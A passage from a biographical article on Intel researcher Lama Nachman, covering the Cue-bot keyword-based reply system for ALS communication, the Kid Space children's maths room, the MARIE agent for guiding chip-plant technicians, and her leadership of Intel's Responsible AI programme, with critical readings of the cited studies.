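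Nachman did not want to adapt ACAT for Scott-Morgan at first, because he could already type with his eyes using existing products and another one seemed a waste of effort. She changed her mind because ACAT was an open system that could connect the parts of his plan, including gaze tracking, a synthetic voice and an animated avatar of his face. CereProc built the voice from recordings of him, and Embody Digital made the avatar.

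Intel worked on gaze control for ACAT and a system that would suggest replies. An eye tracker made by Tobii detected where Scott-Morgan was looking on the screen, and he typed by staring at letters. He could go straight to the letter he wanted, while Hawking had to wait for the cursor. Nachman told Nawrat that word prediction also reduced his typing to about 10% of the letters.

By then, surgeons had removed Scott-Morgan's larynx, so he depended on the system completely. He still left long silences while he typed, which Nachman's second project was meant to shorten.

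### Replies from a keyword

Her team called the result Cue-bot. *Cue-bot* (Kumar, Su and colleagues, 2022), a paper with Nachman as last author, describes how it works. Speech recognition turns the other person's words into text, and a language model suggests keywords for a reply. If a friend asks what Peter is doing on Friday, the suggestions might be "movie", "family" and "home". The user picks one by gaze or types a different one. A second model then writes several replies around the keyword, and the user can choose one, edit it or type their own.

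Kumar and colleagues built the reply model from DialoGPT, a language model with 345 million parameters trained on Reddit conversations. They trained it further on 13,118 everyday conversations. A program picked out the most important words in each reply, so nobody had to label the data by hand. The model learned to write the reply from the conversation and those words.

Kumar, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Response Generation for Assistive Use-cases*, an earlier paper that Nachman also co-wrote, tested whether an extra penalty in training would make the model follow the keyword more closely:

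penalty = the smallest value of −log p(keyword) at any position in the reply

Here p(keyword) is the probability the model gives to the keyword at one position in the reply. The penalty is about 0.1 if the keyword's highest probability at any position is 90%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%. The team found that a weight of 0.005 worked best when they added this penalty to the model's other training goals.

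The keyword appeared in 8.3% of replies when the model did not receive it, in 67.2% when it did, and in 69.4% when the penalty was also applied. Nearly all of the control therefore came from giving the model the keyword. The best version still left it out about three times in ten, though some of those replies may have used a word with a similar meaning. When the team gave the model several keywords at once, which would let users specify more exactly what they wanted to say, the score dropped to about 30%.

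Kumar and colleagues then found that picking a suggested keyword took 10% of the keystrokes and 30% of the time needed to type the whole reply. When people entered their own keyword, it took about 35% of the keystrokes and 60% of the time.

These savings probably overstate the benefit for someone like Scott-Morgan. They were measured against typing every character, but ACAT's word prediction had already cut his typing to about 10% of the letters. The testers were also paid online workers, not people with ALS. But each selection takes much more effort for someone who types with their eyes, so a smaller percentage saving could still matter a lot.

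The earlier paper includes a test of whether people wanted the suggestions. In 121 exchanges, workers saw one reply from the model and one that a person had written for the same keyword. They used the model's reply in 34.7% of exchanges (about 42) and the human one in 29.7% (about 36). The difference is too small to show a real preference, but the result suggests that the model's replies were roughly as acceptable as human ones. The suggestions were often a useful start but not quite what workers wanted to say, and workers edited the text in 60 of the exchanges. When they edited a model reply, they made about 39 word changes per 100 words.

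Nachman hoped in 2020 that Scott-Morgan would have such a system within a year. In May 2022, Kumar and colleagues still listed integration with ACAT and studies with ALS patients as the next steps. Some of the idea has since appeared in the public software. ACAT 2.0 includes ConvAssist, an Intel Labs module that suggests whole sentences for conversations and for communicating with a caregiver.

### Speed against control

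Hawking wanted the software to leave him in control of his words. Nachman told Intel that Scott-Morgan was willing to give up some of that control for a faster conversation, and was open to the idea of "he and the machine learning together".

The more the software writes, the fewer choices the user has to make, which speeds up communication but reduces the user's control. A person who spells out every letter chooses all the wording. Word prediction still leaves the wording to the user but makes some words easier to choose than others. With Cue-bot, the user may decide only the subject, while the model supplies the opinion, tone and humor. The user can always reject a suggested reply, but typing a better one brings back the pause that the system was meant to remove.

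Nachman argues for giving the software more to do because slow communication also limits people's control. She told The Next Web that leaving every decision to people doesn't put them in control if there is little they are able to do. Someone who needs several minutes to compose an answer may find that the conversation has moved on, and then full control over the wording is of little use. This is a good argument for offering suggestions but a weaker one for relying on them, because a fast reply that misrepresents the speaker can be worse than a slow one.

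She also described a risk that grows over time. If a user accepts a suggestion that is only roughly right because it is quick, a system that learns from its user will treat the choice as a preference and offer more replies like it. The user will accept some of those for the same reason, and eventually the replies may reflect what was easy to select more than what the person thinks. Other people might not notice, since they hear only the selected reply.

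As one solution, Nachman was considering letting the software take over temporarily when the user wanted to speed up a conversation, without permanently changing its behavior. The software would then have to learn less from replies the user chose in a hurry than from those they wrote with care. Cue-bot's experiments could not test this because the workers answered separate conversations and the system did not yet learn from its users.

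## Intel Fellow, human-AI research and responsible AI, 2017 to 2026

Cue-bot was one of several projects by Nachman's researchers in which a person and an AI system shared a task. Two others were a maths game for young children and a guide for technicians in chip plants. Nachman also came to lead Intel's Responsible AI programme, the company's rules and reviews for finding and reducing harm from the AI systems it builds.

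### Fellow and Senior Fellow

Nachman probably became an Intel Fellow between June 2017, when Intel still called her a principal engineer, and March 2018, when it called her a Fellow. The Org lists her as a Fellow and lab director since January 2017, but that may be the date she became director. Intel's own titles are better evidence, though its June 2017 page could have been slightly out of date.

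An undated HR Policy Association biography, online by autumn 2025, lists Nachman as a Senior Fellow, a rank above Fellow, with 26 years of experience. MIT Technology Review listed 23 years in 2021. If both figures count from the same year, the biography dates from about 2024 and she had been promoted by then. But someone may have updated the title later without changing the years of experience.

An undated speaker biography from the business podcast Masters of Scale has almost the same wording but still calls her an Intel Fellow. It already says she leads the Responsible AI programme, so she probably took on that role before the promotion.

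### Three names for her lab

Intel still called Nachman director of the Anticipatory Computing Lab in 2020. The Org lists her next lab as the Human & AI Systems Research Lab, with 60 researchers. In the Intel podcast from about 2021, the host introduced her as head of the "relatively newly created" Intelligent Systems Research Lab, which combined several older labs. If Intel used the three names in succession, the second lasted about a year.

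The OECD biography doesn't fit this order well. It names the Anticipatory Computing Lab but lists 24 years of experience, one more than her 2021 biography does. The lab name is probably out of date.

The first name change may not have altered the work much. The Org says the Human & AI Systems lab worked on context-aware and personalized computing, which the Anticipatory Computing Lab also studied. The merger made a clearer difference. Nachman said in the podcast that the new lab brought together social scientists, designers, AI researchers and engineers. The social scientists studied what people needed, and the others worked out what technology would help.

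The merged lab also did more basic research on algorithms. Nachman listed some of the problems that keep AI out of everyday settings: systems lose accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings, need too many examples to learn from, and cannot explain their output.

### Kid Space

Kid Space is an interactive room where children play maths games. The first paper on it, from 2018, has ten authors, not including Nachman. She is the last of 12 authors on a later field study, according to the reference list in *Inspecting Spoken Language Understanding from Kids for Basic Math Learning at Home* (2023). Last place often goes to the head of a lab, so the project is better credited to her group than to her alone.

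Nachman said in the podcast that her team had studied how families use technology. Parents wanted its benefits for their children's education but worried about screen time. Young children also learn maths largely by handling objects on the floor. The team therefore tried to build software that could follow what children were doing in a room, so they would not have to sit at a computer.

In Kid Space, a projector displays a scene on a wall in which an animated teddy bear called Oscar asks children for help. Cameras track the children's poses and gestures and the objects they handle, microphones pick up their voices, and a laser scanner detects where they touch the wall. Software combines these signals to choose Oscar's response, as Aslan, Alyuz and Sharma explain in *Intel Labs' Kid Space Conversational AI Facilitates Collaborative Problem-Solving Among Students* (June 2025). If the children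 push a box against the wall, Oscar can jump onto it.

The games are for children aged five to eight. In one, called NumberGrid, they see a maths clue and touch the right number on a projected grid to water virtual flowers. In another, Oscar responds to the number of flowerpots the cameras detect, according to *Data Augmentation with Paraphrase Generation and Entity Extraction for Multimodal Dialogue System* (2022).

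The team had completed one trial, at a school in Hillsboro, Oregon, when the pandemic began. It then designed a home version that needed only a rug, a laptop and a few accessories, and processed the data on site to protect privacy. Intel dates the pilots to between 2020 and 2022. Aslan and colleagues summarize the results:

| Setting | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Time children spent on task | 100% |
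| Home | Time they were physically active | Nearly 92% |
| Home | Time they looked at the screen | As low as 50% |
| School | Maths test after the sessions | Significantly higher than before |
| School | Children who wanted to play with Oscar again | All 14 |
| School | Three educators' average rating of Oscar | 9.2 out of 10 |

The figures for physical activity and screen time are the most useful because parents had worried about both. After trying the system, parents were significantly less concerned about screen time and lack of social contact. Aslan and colleagues also call the drop in concern about physical activity significant, but report its p-value only as below 0.1, and the usual threshold is 0.05.

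The learning results are weaker. Aslan and colleagues do not mention a comparison group, so the children might have scored higher because they had seen the test before. A perfect score for staying on task also seems unlikely to last, because the children had a new toy and their parents were with them.

The final study, which Intel ran with Purdue University, looked at how well children solve problems together. Fourteen seven-year-old first-graders from bilingual backgrounds played in pairs based on their maths level. The system tracked whether the children in each pair were paying attention to the same thing, how interested they were and what mood they shared. An instructional assistant asked questions and gave hints and praise.

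Pairs worked together better when both children were engaged and when the assistant gave more help. Aslan and colleagues therefore suggest that software could use joint engagement as an indirect measure of cooperation and report it to a teacher. This is a reasonable use because a teacher can't watch every pair at once.

The study provides little evidence that Oscar improves cooperation. The help associated with better teamwork came from the assistant, who may have found it easier to help pairs that were already talking. The sample of seven pairs is also very small. Their teachers said all the children had strong social skills, long attention spans and a positive attitude to maths, so an ordinary class would be a harder test. The earlier school results also came from 14 children, possibly the same group.

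Aslan and colleagues say that Kid Space would need design changes before it could support this kind of teamwork. They do not mention plans for a product.

### Guiding technicians through a task

Chip plants are highly automated but still employ many people. A technician might repair a machine or set it up to make a different processor, and each job has its own written specification. Nachman said in the podcast that novices don't know all the steps and experts sometimes skip one. She wanted an AI system to recognize what a technician was doing and supply the information needed for the next step. When the system made a mistake, an expert could correct it, and it could then pass what it had learned on to other workers.

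Manuvinakurike, Miret and colleagues proposed such a system in *Human-in-the-Loop Approaches For Task Guidance In Manufacturing Settings* (2022). Nachman did not co-write that paper, but she is the last author of two later ones. *QA-TOOLBOX* (Manuvinakurike, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) explores using language models to expand a collection of sample conversations with technicians. *Thoughts without Thinking* (Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues, 2025) tests the system, called MARIE.

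MARIE is a chain of small programs called agents, many of which use a language model. Suppose a technician asks how to remove a part. Two agents use camera images to identify the objects in view and the action in progress. A planning agent decides which other agents to use. One can rewrite the question to include details from the camera images, and another searches the specification for relevant passages. The system then writes an answer if an "answer planner" finds that there is enough information, and otherwise asks the technician a question. A safety agent checks the response before the technician sees it.

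Manuvinakurike and colleagues tested how well MARIE answered questions, using toy vehicles in place of factory machines. They wrote 43 questions for each of three toys, such as which way to turn the screws. Interviews with technicians produced another 152, about the workplace and the assistant itself, including how it would protect their data. The interviews also showed that technicians greatly overestimated what AI assistants can do.

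The team compared three ordinary language models with three versions trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Some researchers hope this chain-of-thought reasoning will let users see why a system gave a particular answer. An answer scored 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct or confusing, 0 if wrong and −1 if dangerous.

Three of the authors scored a sample, and the language model GPT-4o scored 2,529 items. That is nine items for each of the 281 questions, which matches answers from six models plus the written reasoning from three.

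The ordinary models gave significantly better answers. The quality of the reasoning was only weakly related to the quality of the answer, so a technician could not judge from it whether to trust the result. When asked what a toy truck's dump box was connected to, one model began with the toy but then started describing a real vehicle. Its answer was about a clutch and a transmission, which the toy doesn't have.

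MARIE was also asked whether it could communicate in several languages. It answered that it could use only English, but it replied sensibly when the team wrote to it in German.

All the models in the comparison were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger reasoning models. The test used versions of Llama and Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning, not DeepSeek's full model. However, *Evaluating Trustworthiness of Explanations in Agentic AI Systems*, an account of the study for a general audience by Watkins, Moss and Manuvinakurike, refers to "models like DeepSeek".

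GPT-4o was also an unreliable judge. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4o and the human scorers reached 0.48 for the interview questions and only 0.28 for the questions about toys. The human scores are therefore more trustworthy, but the scorers helped build the system.

No technician used MARIE in this test, which measured the quality of its answers but not whether the guidance makes people faster or prevents mistakes. Watkins and colleagues also warn that fluent reasoning might persuade users to believe a wrong answer. This is plausible, but testing it would require showing users the reasoning and measuring how often they believed wrong answers because of it.

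### What she wants AI to do

In 2020 Nachman argued for letting Scott-Morgan's software do more. About a year later, in the podcast, she put more weight on what people should contribute, describing the goal as "bringing the best of the human and the best of your AI system".

Nachman would divide the work between AI, which is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, and people, who are better at learning from a few examples in unclear situations. She thought most real problems need both, so she opposed the assumption that progress with AI has to mean replacing people.

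Nachman's examples suggest that people should choose the goal and be able to correct the system. Technicians can tell MARIE that it has misidentified a part, and parents can insist that learning stays "as analog as possible". She did not list decisions that only people should make.

This division may not last, because it depends on what AI is bad at. Each correction from an expert also makes the system a little less dependent on experts. A company could use that to train new technicians faster or to employ fewer of them. Nachman's argument explains why people and AI can perform better together than either can alone, but not which option a company will choose.

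In an undated remark quoted by Masters of Scale, Nachman spoke more optimistically about AI enabling "a much wider spectrum of people to bring their creativity to the table". This fits her accessibility work, which she described in the podcast as an effort to give people fair outcomes whatever their abilities.

Privacy was the risk she discussed in most detail. Older people told her researchers that they would accept a system that checked whether they were managing at home, because it could help them live there longer, but they did not want a camera. Her lab therefore studied how to detect activity from Wi-Fi. A moving body disturbs the radio signals, and software can learn which disturbances come from someone walking around the kitchen. An early prototype could also detect breathing, which moves the chest slightly but in a regular rhythm.

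Nachman's principle was to "reduce the gap between what is being sensed and what's being inferred". A camera that checks whether someone has made dinner also records their face, their clothes and any visitors. Wi-Fi sensing collects much less unnecessary data, but it doesn't protect people from misuse of what the system infers. For example, an insurer might be very interested in how often someone gets out of bed, whichever sensor detected it.

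The principle is also harder to apply in a factory. Nachman acknowledged that recognizing a person's actions can require detailed images, and MARIE uses cameras. A manager could count a technician's mistakes from the same recordings that help the technician find the next step.

### Responsible AI at Intel

The HR Policy Association and Masters of Scale credit Nachman with leading Intel's Responsible AI programme and its advisory council, but neither gives a start date. Elizabeth Watkins, a social scientist in Nachman's lab who also worked on MARIE, was a member of the council.

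Nachman said in the podcast that Intel asks about risk "even before you start developing". She separated the ethical question of whether anyone should build a system at all, which the early review tries to settle, from the question of how the team builds it. A home monitor with an acceptable purpose might still be unacceptable because it uses a camera when Wi-Fi would be enough.

For her own lab, she described three further checks:

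- Developers ask what is the least data they can collect, and process it close to the sensor so that they do not have to send raw recordings elsewhere.
- They consider whether the system will work fairly for people with different abilities.
- They look for bias that an algorithm may have picked up from its data.

Early review helps because a team with only a proposal can change direction more easily than one that has spent two years on a product and has strong reasons to defend it. But some problems appear only in use. The researchers found MARIE's misleading explanations, for example, by running the system and reading its output.

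The main uncertainty is how much power the council has. Nachman did not say in the podcast whether it can stop a project or only give advice, and this information is not in the biographies either. The biographies also don't include the number of projects it has reviewed, changed or rejected, so there is no good evidence of how much harm the programme has prevented. Nachman led both the programme and a lab that develops AI, which gave her technical knowledge but would create a conflict of interest if the council reviewed her own projects.

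Evidence is scarce at other companies too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research up to August 2025, found that most studies had looked at older predictive systems and few had examined how companies handle generative AI. The review recommends following teams over long periods to learn whether responsible AI practices last, which would be a good way to study Intel's council.

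### Outside roles and present post

The HR Policy Association's biography of Nachman credits her with more than 80 publications and with editing two journals: *IMWUT*, on interactive, mobile and wearable technology, and *TIOT*, on the internet of things. The biography attributes *TIOT* to the engineering society IEEE, but the journal with that abbreviation belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery. She has also served on committees that select conference papers.

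The OECD lists her as a business member of ONE AI, its network of experts on AI policy, but the page gives an old title for her and may be out of date. She is on the advisory board of her old department at Wisconsin.

The most recent dated Intel source for Nachman's post is a June 2025 article by Aslan and colleagues, which lists her as leading the Intelligent Systems Research Lab. HR Policy Association's biography listed the same job that autumn. Sachin Katti, whose responsibilities had included Intel Labs, left Intel in November 2025, and the company named Pushkar Ranade chief technology officer on May 4, 2026. Neither change shows what happened to Nachman's position.

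Nachman was a Senior Fellow and lab director at Intel in 2025, but the Wisconsin board's 2026 list gives her affiliation as "Independent". She may have left Intel, or she may serve on the board in a personal capacity. Without an announcement from her or the company, it is safer not to present either title as current.
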